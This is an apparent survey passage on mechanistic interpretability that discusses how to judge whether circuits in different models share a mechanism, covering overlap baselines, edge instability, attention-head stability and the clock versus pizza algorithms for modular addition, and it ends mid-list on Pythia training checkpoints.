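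Shared components aren't independent evidence when they appear for a common reason, such as the search's preference for MLP blocks. If they were independent, nine of them with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would together be worth slightly more than one matched intervention. But an entry that appears on every list has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so adding more such entries doesn't help. The 28 MLP blocks in Llama's addition circuits come close to this, because each was certain or nearly certain to appear on both lists whatever the two models do with it.

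Li and Subramani's results suggest that 0.7 may be a generous figure for "different". In the Gemma models, every pair of tasks had a Jaccard index of at least 0.62 under EAP-IG, so a threshold of 0.6 would have counted all 15 pairs as sharing a mechanism. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are the one pair for which a shared mechanism is very plausible, because they come from the same benchmark, and their component circuits overlap at 0.76 to 0.96 depending on the model. The circuits for logic and indirect object identification in the Gemma models overlap even more.

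Neuron lists do much better on this test. The two ARC tasks have a Jaccard index of 0.35 to 0.56, and no other pair in any model exceeds 0.19, so any threshold between 0.19 and 0.35 separates the plausible pair from the rest. But this calibration rests on only one plausible pair in five related models. The neuron lists are also incomplete, because the neurons that recur across prompts make up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged, so for one task out of six the list evidently missed what the task depends on.

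Neuron lists are well suited to comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, because fine-tuning preserves the numbering of neurons. Llama 3.2 3B has 229,376 MLP neurons, and the EAP-IG addition circuits of its two versions contain about 900 each. Two random lists of that length would share three or four neurons on average, so an overlap of several hundred would be very unlikely to arise by chance, whereas sharing 28 MLP blocks is guaranteed. Such an overlap would still show only that the same neurons matter in both versions, because the later layers could read those neurons differently after fine-tuning, as R reads M differently from P.

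Brain-imaging researchers have argued about the same inference, which they call "reverse inference", for two decades. For example, a researcher might conclude that a person was processing language because a scan shows activity in Broca's area, a region that many earlier studies have linked to language. In *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack used a database of published experiments to calculate that activity in Broca's area should raise the probability of language processing from 0.5 to only about 0.69, because many experiments without a language task also activate the region.

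In the best-known reply, *Reverse Inference Is Not a Fallacy per se* (2014), Florian Hutzler argued that Poldrack's calculation is too pessimistic for many experiments, because it averages over every kind of task, while researchers know which task their participants were doing. A region that responds to many processes might respond to only one of those that are plausible in that task.

Hutzler's argument also applies to circuits. If two models both do indirect object identification, the relevant baseline is how often a component appears across the different ways of solving that task. A head that copies names might appear in only some of them, in which case finding one in both models would be useful evidence that they share a mechanism. A large MLP block would probably appear in all of them. So we still need a baseline when we know the task, but we rarely have it for language models, because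 measuring it requires several models known to solve the same task in different ways.

### What node lists leave out

The calculations so far treat a circuit as a list of nodes and ignore the connections between them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* shows how much those connections can differ even within one model. Its 64% node overlap and 4% edge overlap come from two circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2. One has 1,158 edges and the other has 1,289, out of about 32,500, and they share 96. Each circuit gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every test prompt when the researchers set all edges outside it to zero.

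The two circuits are so different because the researchers penalized the second search for choosing edges from the first circuit. The result shows that a second, nearly separate circuit exists, but not how similar two circuits would usually be. When the researchers ran the search twice without the penalty, from different random starting points, the circuits shared 18.5% of their edges.

The gap between 64% and 4% is also less striking when compared with chance. The two circuits use 68% and 73% of the model's nodes, and random node lists of those lengths would have a Jaccard index of about 0.54. Random edge lists as long as the real ones would share about 46 edges and have an index of about 0.02. Both observed figures are therefore higher than chance but not far from it, and most of the gap between them comes from the node lists being long and the edge lists short. The remaining gap is still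 a serious problem for node comparisons, because a 64% overlap can be mistaken for substantial agreement when the circuits share almost none of their edges.

Edge lists are less stable than one might hope, even when nobody penalises overlap. The paper ran its search 20 times on indirect object identification from different random starts. The circuits had 987 edges on average and were almost perfectly accurate, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them, while 6,560 appeared in at least one. It then varied details of other search methods that shouldn't matter:

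- The automated search of Conmy and colleagues tests edges one at a time, and has to go through the heads of a layer in some order. Changing only that order gave different circuits. In one setting, 174 edges appeared in every run and 608 in at least one.
- Standard edge attribution patching returned different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts.
- A method called edge pruning gave circuits that shared at least 34% of their edges when it had to match the model's full output distribution. When it only had to get the task right, the least similar pair shared 6%.

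*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that a model has many separate mechanisms for one task, and that a search finds one of them. Some of these circuits may instead compute the same thing with different edges, and counting shared edges can't distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, if two searches on model A share only 18.5% of their edges, a 15% overlap between A and B is hardly evidence that the models differ. A researcher needs to know how much the circuits from separate searches on one model overlap before judging the overlap between two models.

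Repeating the search can also show when a list is incomplete. The paper intersected many circuits and arrived at one with three edges, which run from the input to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. These edges alone solve 86.7% of the prompts. In the full model, cutting any one of them leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduces it to about 31%. A search that scores each edge by removing it alone from the full model would probably leave out all three.

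A fine-tuned model's components correspond to those of the original, so we can compare how they are connected in each. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem it was initially bad at. They used EAP-IG to extract a circuit containing 5% of the edges at successive checkpoints, then counted how many nodes and edges changed from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the number in the original circuit. On the three tasks whose figures they highlight (addition and subtraction, number sequences, and least common multiples), edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The edges that were added or removed were mostly in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little.

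Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning mainly adds a few components to an existing circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between those results and their own to the choice of task, because the earlier studies used tasks that the base model could already do well. If they are right, whether a circuit persists through fine-tuning depends on how much the model had left to learn, and results from easy tasks won't carry over to hard ones.

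The measure itself may cause some of the difference between nodes and edges. If a node counts as part of the circuit whenever any of its edges does, it can lose most of its connections and gain new ones while staying on the list, so nodes will seem to persist under almost any rewiring. This weakens the claim that fine-tuning specifically targets connections, but it strengthens the case against node lists, which can stay the same while most of the circuit they are supposed to summarise changes.

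In the same study, the circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour well before fine-tuning, when the model got most answers wrong. Faithfulness was above 80% on four of the tasks and 77.5% on addition and subtraction. A faithful circuit reproduces whatever the model does, including its mistakes. This complicates comparisons of circuits before and after training, because the base model and the fine-tuned model can both have a faithful "addition circuit", with many of the same nodes, even if only the fine-tuned model can add.

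Changes in the edges did prove useful for fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves compute by training small added matrices instead of the full weights. When the researchers gave larger matrices to the layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy was 2.46% higher on average than with standard LoRA of a similar size. This suggests that the edge lists identified layers that fine-tuning needed to change more, but it doesn't show what information the changed edges carry.

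### Heads in models trained from scratch

Comparisons between separately trained models can't rely on matching head numbers. They have to specify some other respect in which the components correspond. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five:

| Axis | Two components correspond if they … |
| --- | --- |
| Functional | meet the same definition of a function, wherever they are |
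| Positional | sit at a similar absolute or relative depth |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | interact with other components in a similar way |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

A shared "MLP 20" is a match on the positional axis only, and a shared "induction head" is a match on the functional axis. Routing belongs to the relational axis. Trott regards a functional match as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only match that is strictly necessary. He thinks matches on the other axes add confidence and help describe how models differ. But the block M in P and R matches on the functional axis, and only the relational axis distinguishes the two models.

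Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. He used Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has nine versions that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights, among other things. At 16 points in training, he measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token, averaged over sentences from a collection of English stories.

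In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and ended up with stronger ones. The location of the heads was much less consistent than the timing. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and the different sizes agreed only loosely on relative depth. If we compared these models by position labels, we would often miss a kind of head that they all have.

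Agreement in timing needs a baseline, just as overlap between component lists does. Trott notes that several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form between about 2 billion and 10 billion tokens. Two heads with different functions could therefore have similar training curves, so a correlation of 0.99 might not be strong evidence that two heads are of the same kind. Comparing the training curves of previous-token heads with those of other kinds of head would show how strong the evidence is. Trott also points out that he identified the heads by their attention alone and didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

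Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked more broadly whether the same heads reappear when someone retrains the same architecture from a new random start. They trained 26 small architectures similar to GPT-2, with 2 to 12 layers, repeating the training 5 times for each 12-layer version and 50 times for each of the others. Because head numbering is arbitrary, they recorded each head's attention patterns on 100 prompts and found the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs. A head's stability is its average similarity to these best matches, and it equals 1 if every run contains a head with an identical pattern.

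Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models and on longer prompts. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches were still at a similar depth. So a head's relative depth gives some information about where its match will be, even though its number doesn't.

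A stability score near 1.0 in the first layer may partly reflect a lack of variety among its heads, much as the perfect overlap between two Gemma circuits reflects a lack of alternatives to MLP blocks. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same layer of the same model, and found that heads in early and late layers tend to resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are more distinctive. When a head resembles the rest of its layer, almost any head in that layer of another training run will be a close match. The matching method also allows several heads to be paired with the same head. A good match would be better evidence for a distinctive head in the middle layers, but good matches are rarer there.

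To test whether the unstable heads were important, the researchers ablated heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important. The correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so the trend across layers is only suggestive. If it holds in larger models, the heads that most need explaining will often have no obvious counterpart in another model.

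Two other findings affect how we should interpret heads that fail to match. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads more stable across runs in the deeper models, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. The similarity of two models' heads can therefore depend partly on a training setting that barely affects performance. The residual stream was also more similar across runs than the heads that write to it. The researchers used a different similarity measure for the stream, so the size of that difference is hard to interpret, but the result is consistent with different sets of heads adding up to similar totals. In that case, a head-by-head comparison would understate how much the models have in common.

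The stability score also compares only where heads attend, so two heads could score 1 and still write different information to the residual stream.

### Using overlap to choose experiments

Overlap is more useful for choosing which components to test than for establishing whether two models share a mechanism. Llama 3.2 3B has 700 heads and MLP blocks, and running matched interventions on all of them in two models would take a lot of compute. The addition circuit contains 57 of them. Removing the 17 that appear in all six of Li and Subramani's circuits leaves 40 (26 heads and 14 MLP blocks), which are reasonable places to start looking for a mechanism specific to addition.

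How well subtracting the common components works seems to depend on the task. Li and Subramani ablated the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's, using stricter circuits whose components had to make the top 10% for every prompt. For addition, this removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the supposedly specific components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Subtraction therefore produced a good list of candidates for only one of the six tasks, and the researchers needed the ablations to identify which one.

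Differences between lists can also suggest experiments. If an edge appears after fine-tuning, a researcher can cut it in the fine-tuned model and check whether the new ability disappears. If a head appears in model A's circuit but not in model B's, a researcher can look in B for a head with a similar attention pattern, then patch both heads. Repeating the search several times before either experiment helps researchers avoid testing differences that would not appear in a second run.

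Components that appear on every list shouldn't be dropped altogether. Their presence on two lists is no evidence either way about whether the two models use them in the same way, and a large block that every task depends on could serve many different purposes. For example, MLP 20 is in the addition circuits of both versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Finding out whether fine-tuning changed what the later layers do with its output would require changing that output in both versions and comparing the results.

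## Two algorithms behind the same circular features: small networks trained on modular addition

A block like MLP 20 is hard to interpret partly because a language model uses it for so many things. Small networks that learn a single task are much easier to analyze, and modular addition has become a standard task for this purpose. Networks trained on it often represent numbers as points on a circle. In 2023, researchers reported two different algorithms that use these circles. Others have since argued that the two are the same algorithm.

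Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Most of the experiments below use a clock with 59 numbers. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs a logit for each possible answer c. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check all of them.

The network first turns each number into a vector, its embedding. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular embeddings as a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of this task. In a suitable pair of directions, the number a lies at the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k is the angle between consecutive numbers. On a clock face, k = 2π/12, or 30 degrees. A network can place consecutive numbers further apart, so in general k = 2πf/p, where p is the modulus and f is a whole number called the frequency. Most networks use several circles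 with different frequencies.

Similar circles occur in large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that when Llama works out what time it is four hours after 18:00, groups of neurons with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 each represent the sum, 22, on a separate plane. Very different models could therefore share the function label "represents numbers on a circle".

### Multiplying the coordinates or averaging the points

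Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe both algorithms. The clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles of the two numbers. To do this, it multiplies their coordinates:

cos(k(a+b)) = cos(ka)·cos(kb) − sin(ka)·sin(kb)
sin(k(a+b)) = sin(ka)·cos(kb) + cos(ka)·sin(kb)

It then compares the resulting point with the position of each possible answer c, by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the two products. The total simplifies to

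logit(c) = cos(k(a+b−c))

The logit is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, the answer 2 gets a logit of 1 and the answer 3 gets cos(330°), or 0.87.

Every term in the first two equations is a product of a function of a and a function of b. Attention can compute these products because a head multiplies its input by attention weights that also depend on the input. If the weights are constant, the head can only add or average.

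The pizza algorithm starts from that average, the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

(cos(ka) + cos(kb))/2 = cos(k(a−b)/2)·cos(k(a+b)/2)
(sin(ka) + sin(kb))/2 = cos(k(a−b)/2)·sin(k(a+b)/2)

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite it if cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative. The network therefore has to double the angle, which also removes the ambiguity, because two opposite directions become the same when doubled. An MLP can do this approximately. Its neurons set negative inputs to zero (an operation called ReLU), pairs of them can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The result is

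logit(c) = |cos(k(a−b)/2)|·cos(k(a+b−c))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza, which gives the Pizza algorithm its name.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how trained networks double the angle. Each neuron responds most to midpoints in one direction, and it supports answers at twice that angle. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

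∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)]·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

In the network they studied most closely, the sum over neurons came within 3–5% of the integral. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubling in two-layer networks and describes it as a majority vote. Each neuron's vote is noisy, but the errors cancel because the neurons' directions are spread evenly around the circle.

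### Why the pizza needs more than one circle

The two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|. For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, a − b = 2, so the factor is cos(30°), or 0.87. The right answer still gets the highest logit, but its lead is slightly smaller. For 8 + 2, a − b = 6 and the factor is cos(90°), which is 0. Because 8 and 2 are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer gets a logit of 0. The same happens for 7 + 1, where the answer is 8 instead of 10 but a − b is still 6. The clock algorithm avoids this problem because its logit for the right answer is always 1.

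With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the three main circles have frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. The formula implies that the factor drops to about 0.03 for numbers 26 apart on the first circle, 10 apart on the second and 2 apart on the third. At each of these distances, at least one of the other circles has a factor above 0.5, so adding the logits from all three compensates for the weak one. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three.

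Adding frequencies isn't enough on the 12-hour clock. For 8 + 2, every odd frequency gives a factor of 0, and every even frequency gives the same logit to 10 and to 4. A variant that Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza would solve this. It places the numbers at twice the usual angle, so 8 and 2 both land at 120 degrees, and it gives the highest logit to the answer opposite their midpoint on the original circle. That answer is 10, at 300 degrees. They also found such circles in their 59-number network, but removing them after training only lowered its accuracy to 99.7%.

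### Tests that separate the two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. Both learned modular addition and had circular embeddings. If the researchers had compared only the embeddings and the answers, they would have concluded that the networks worked alike.

Their first test measures how a logit responds to tiny changes in each of the two embeddings. An ideal pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect. In a clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's. The average similarity between the two responses, called gradient symmetricity, was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

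The next test, called distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of the correct answers. It divides how much these logits vary among input pairs with the same difference a − b by how much they vary across all pairs. The ratio is 0 for an ideal pizza with a single circle, because the difference fully determines the logit. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

The researchers also removed all but one circle from each network's embeddings. The constant-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. With a single circle left, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

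Of these tests, distance irrelevance is observational, since it describes the outputs of normal runs. Gradient symmetricity is closer to an intervention, because it predicts what a very small change to the embeddings would do. Isolating a circle is an intervention, because it ablates everything else in the embeddings. The researchers did this in both networks, and it exposed errors that don't appear in normal runs because other circles in the intact network compensate for them.

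A more direct matched intervention, based on the formulas, would put the sum of the two embeddings in the first position and zero in the second. An ideal pizza would give the same logits as before because the sum hasn't changed, while an ideal clock would give every answer a logit of 0 because it would be multiplying by zero. Gradient symmetricity tests the same property with very small changes.

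### Which networks learn which algorithm

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers whose attention weights were a mix of constant and ordinary attention. They called the mixing proportion the attention rate, with 0 for constant attention and 1 for ordinary attention. Among networks with circular embeddings, low rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks. In wider networks, the switch to clocks happened at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

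Architecture alone doesn't determine whether a network counts as a clock or a pizza. After several attempts, the researchers trained a wide transformer with fully ordinary attention that counted as a pizza on both measures (gradient symmetricity 0.995, distance irrelevance 0.156). They suggest that networks near the boundary between the two might use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. One network with ordinary attention showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded, so a network's label can also depend on when in training it is measured.

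Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task met the researchers' criterion for circular embeddings, and the share was 6–12% for networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms behind these for later work.

Networks can also be hard to classify from their outputs. In a constant-attention network that Yip and colleagues examined, the clock formula fitted the logits better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86). They traced this to a weak second component in each neuron, at twice the neuron's main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a−b))·cos(k(a+b−c)). For 8 + 2 on the 12-hour clock, −cos(180°) is 1, so the extra term is strongest where the pizza's own factor is 0. When they counted only the part of the logits from the absolute-value component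 of ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better (0.99 compared with 0.85). A researcher looking only at the full logits would probably have called this network a clock, even though its attention can't multiply the inputs.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measure how similar the two output patterns are. They generated ideal logits from each formula and fitted them with the terms of the other. In both directions, the fit explained 81% of the variance. Two other statistics did separate the patterns, and none of the trained networks looked like a pizza on either. One of these statistics, distance irrelevance, was above 0.97 in every network. But these networks have no attention layer, so they can't multiply the inputs in the way attributed to the clock. A clock-like output pattern therefore doesn't establish that a network multiplies its inputs through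 attention.

### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same general procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets us replace one large modular sum with several small ones. Take 50 + 51 (mod 91), where 91 = 7 × 13:

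1. Modulo 7, the numbers are 1 and 2, so the sum is 3. The answer is therefore 3, 10, 17 or another number that leaves remainder 3.
2. Modulo 13, the numbers are 11 and 12, so the sum is 10. The answer is therefore 10, 23, 36 or another number that leaves remainder 10.
3. Only one number from 0 to 90 is in both groups, and that is 10.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore group numbers that are close together on a circle, rather than numbers that share a remainder. On a circle with frequency 17, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than two full turns (118). A neuron that responds most to 0 will respond almost as strongly to 7 and 52, and a little less to 14 and 45. It then raises the logits of a similar group of answers. Another frequency groups the numbers differently, so the right answer is the one whose logit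 is raised strongly by every frequency.

The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the highest possible logit, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a 10% lead. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight are enough. In experiments on clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically.

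McCracken and colleagues also intervened to test their account of the neurons, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves. The networks remained accurate across a wide range of training settings. In the first MLP layer, the same form worked for all the architectures: one wave that depends on a plus another that depends on b. If a network used the clock algorithm, in which attention adds the angles, we would expect this layer to receive waves that depend on a + b instead.

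The claim that all these networks share an algorithm is weaker than it may sound. The definition of a group of nearby numbers is so broad that any neuron that follows a sine wave satisfies it, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the finding that the neurons follow sine waves. The theorem about frequencies also assumes that each one contributes cos(k(a+b−c)), which is the clock's formula and lacks the factor that causes the pizza's failures. In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place their procedure at Marr's computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves, while the dispute between the clock and the pizza is about how the networks solve it.

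Some of the same researchers later made the stronger claim, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the networks labelled clocks and pizzas also resemble each other in detail. They downloaded one of each from Zhong and colleagues' collection and examined groups of first-layer MLP neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, the shape made by the midpoints between pairs of numbers on a circle, whereas an ideal clock would have produced only a circle.

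They then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. In networks with constant or ordinary attention, those pairs mostly had a close to b, and the two distributions were at most 0.034 apart on their measure. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, were much further from both, at 0.17 or more. Their neurons keep the positions of a and b separate, so the points form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc. Adding the coordinates of a and b turns the torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore see all these networks as taking different routes from a torus, which represents every pair (a, b), to a circle, which represents every sum.

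This is good evidence that the original account of the clock was too simple, but some differences between the two types of network remain. The 0.034 gap is statistically significant. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also carry a wave that depends on a + b, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplying. Neither of the measures that Zhong and colleagues proposed always identifies the architecture, but gradient symmetricity differed a lot between the two types. The distance was 0.78, a "very strong difference" according to the paper's table, although according to its text the two types are very close on all metrics.

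The discs are also observational evidence: they show what reaches the first MLP layer, but not what the later weights do with it. The toy models P and R had identical values in their shared block but used them differently, so two networks could in principle share a disc and use it differently. A more direct test would isolate the same kind of circle in many networks of both types and record which sums fail.

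### The answer depends on the level of description

Papers from 2026 differ in how they count algorithms. In one, He and colleagues cite the work on clocks and pizzas alongside that of McCracken and colleagues as examples of one discovery, that networks turn addition into rotation. In another, Sager and colleagues treat the pizza as a separate algorithm and check that their networks don't use it.

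Sager and colleagues also show how much two networks can differ while having the same algorithm by this standard. They trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on sums modulo 31. Ordinary training concentrated the computation in about 154 of these neurons, while giving every neuron a learning signal of equal size spread it over about 254. Both versions passed the checks for the same Fourier computation, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%. But the concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, while the distributed ones coped better when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

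Whether two networks count as the same therefore depends on what we want to predict:

| Question | Description needed | Do an ideal clock and an ideal pizza match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the right answer to each sum? | The task | Yes |
| Roughly how does the number of frequencies grow with the modulus? | Several frequencies that jointly pick out one answer | Yes |
| Which sums fail if only one circle is left? | Multiplying or averaging | No |
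| How well does the network cope with losing neurons? | How the computation is spread over neurons | Unclear, since two networks with the same algorithm can differ |

The choice of level also determines which interventions are informative. Removing a network's most important frequencies should damage both a clock and a pizza, which someone interested only in the general procedure could count as a match. Isolating one circle and comparing opposite pairs with neighbouring ones should distinguish the two. Both are matched interventions on the same two networks, so researchers need to say beforehand which differences would count against a shared mechanism. Formal criteria for equivalent interpretations have to make that choice explicit.

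## Running the same interventions on each system

Researchers can also run matched interventions on language models, usually with a rougher idea of what each algorithm would predict than they have for modular addition. The design has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that both systems show, and find a circuit for it in each with the same method.
2. Decide which parts of the two circuits correspond.
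3. Apply the same intervention to corresponding parts, on inputs that match as closely as possible.
4. Compare the effects of the interventions instead of the names of the parts.

The two systems can be two models, or one model on two tasks or two kinds of input. The logic is the same, but step 2 is much easier within one model, because head 5.3 is the same head whatever the prompt. A researcher can keep only the circuit for one kind of input, ablate everything else, and see whether the model still handles the other kind. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this a cross-condition transfer test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The test has no direct equivalent for separately trained models, because their head numbers don't correspond, so researchers usually match those models' parts by role.

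### Two models: English and Chinese

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 small, trained on English text, with a distilled version of CPM, a model trained on Chinese. The two models they compared have the same architecture. They translated prompts for indirect object identification into Chinese and searched both models for important heads using path patching, which replaces what a component sends along one route and leaves its other outputs unchanged. They then used the tests Wang and colleagues had devised for GPT-2 to work out what each of these heads does.

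| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small | Heads in CPM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate token head (detects that a name has occurred before) | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1.8, 4.2 |
| Induction head | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4.1, 5.5 |
| Name mover head | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 8.9, 9.10, 11.7 |
| Negative name mover head | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| Copy suppression head | none | 11.2 |

The two models share the main roles but almost none of the head numbers. Head 5.5 is an induction head in both, but only by coincidence.

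GPT-2's circuit also has S-inhibition heads, which keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. If CPM uses the same algorithm, ablating its S-inhibition head, 7.0, should stop its name movers from promoting the correct name over the repeated one. When Zhang and colleagues ablated that head, the name movers started to promote both names.

The two circuits use largely the same algorithm but differ in routing near the output. GPT-2's negative name movers lower the logits of names and depend on the S-inhibition heads. CPM's copy suppression head lowers the logit of the repeated name and reads directly from the duplicate token heads.

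This is good evidence that the models share an algorithm in outline, but weaker evidence that they share the details. Zhang and colleagues looked in CPM for roles already known from GPT-2, which makes an unfamiliar step easier to miss. CPM is also worse at the task, ranking the right name first on 57.5% of prompts, compared with 97.5% for GPT-2. Part of what they found in CPM may therefore belong to a mechanism that often fails.

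### Six models that compare numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) found less agreement on a simpler task. They gave six models prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", on which every model was at least 98% accurate. Swapping the two numbers reverses the answer, so they patched activations between the original and swapped prompts. In all six models, patching at the first digit of either number noticeably changed the answer.

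They then patched the output of each head at the last token. An effect of 1 in the table means patching one head restored the whole difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. To find the layer where the answer first appears, they also plotted the residual stream along its two leading principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and checked whether "yes" and "no" prompts formed separate groups.

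| Model | Strongest head (effect) | Second strongest (effect) | Where "yes" and "no" first separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.20) | Just after layer 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 (0.32) | 17.11 (0.28) | Just after layer 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | Just after layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | Just after layer 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | Around layer 13 |
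| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | Partly from layer 18 |

In the Qwen models, the answer seems to enter the residual stream when the strongest heads write it. In Llama and Gemma, it is already there when the strongest heads run, so those heads probably pass on or amplify something that earlier components computed. Position labels would not have revealed this difference between Gemma and the Qwen models, because their strongest heads are all about 60% of the way through the model.

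Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen circuit doesn't carry over to the other families. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the plots, because they ran path patching only on the Qwen models. Plots of two principal components can miss information in other directions, so the answer could be present in the Qwen models earlier than the plots suggest. Bhardia and colleagues also argue that Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads. The patching scores support this for Gemma but not clearly for Llama, whose strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, a larger lead than in any of the Qwen models.

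The evidence for a common circuit is also uneven across the four Qwen models, good for two and weaker for the other two. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, a single earlier head feeds both of the strongest heads, and patching those paths has effects of 0.10 to 0.25. The strongest paths reported for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B have effects of only 0.06 and 0.02.

### One model at many points in training

Checkpoints from a single training run are different networks, but their components keep the same numbers. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used this in one of the first large tests of whether an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), they followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly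 stopped being one at about 30 billion. As heads lost their roles, others took over, and the model still performed the task.

Comparing these checkpoints by position label would wrongly treat head 4.6 as the same component, even though it has two different roles. It would also fail to match the name movers, because that role passes between heads with different labels.

To test the algorithm itself, Tigges and colleagues divided indirect object identification into three steps:

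1. Induction heads and duplicate token heads inform the S-inhibition heads.
2. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers.
3. The name movers and copy suppression heads set the output.

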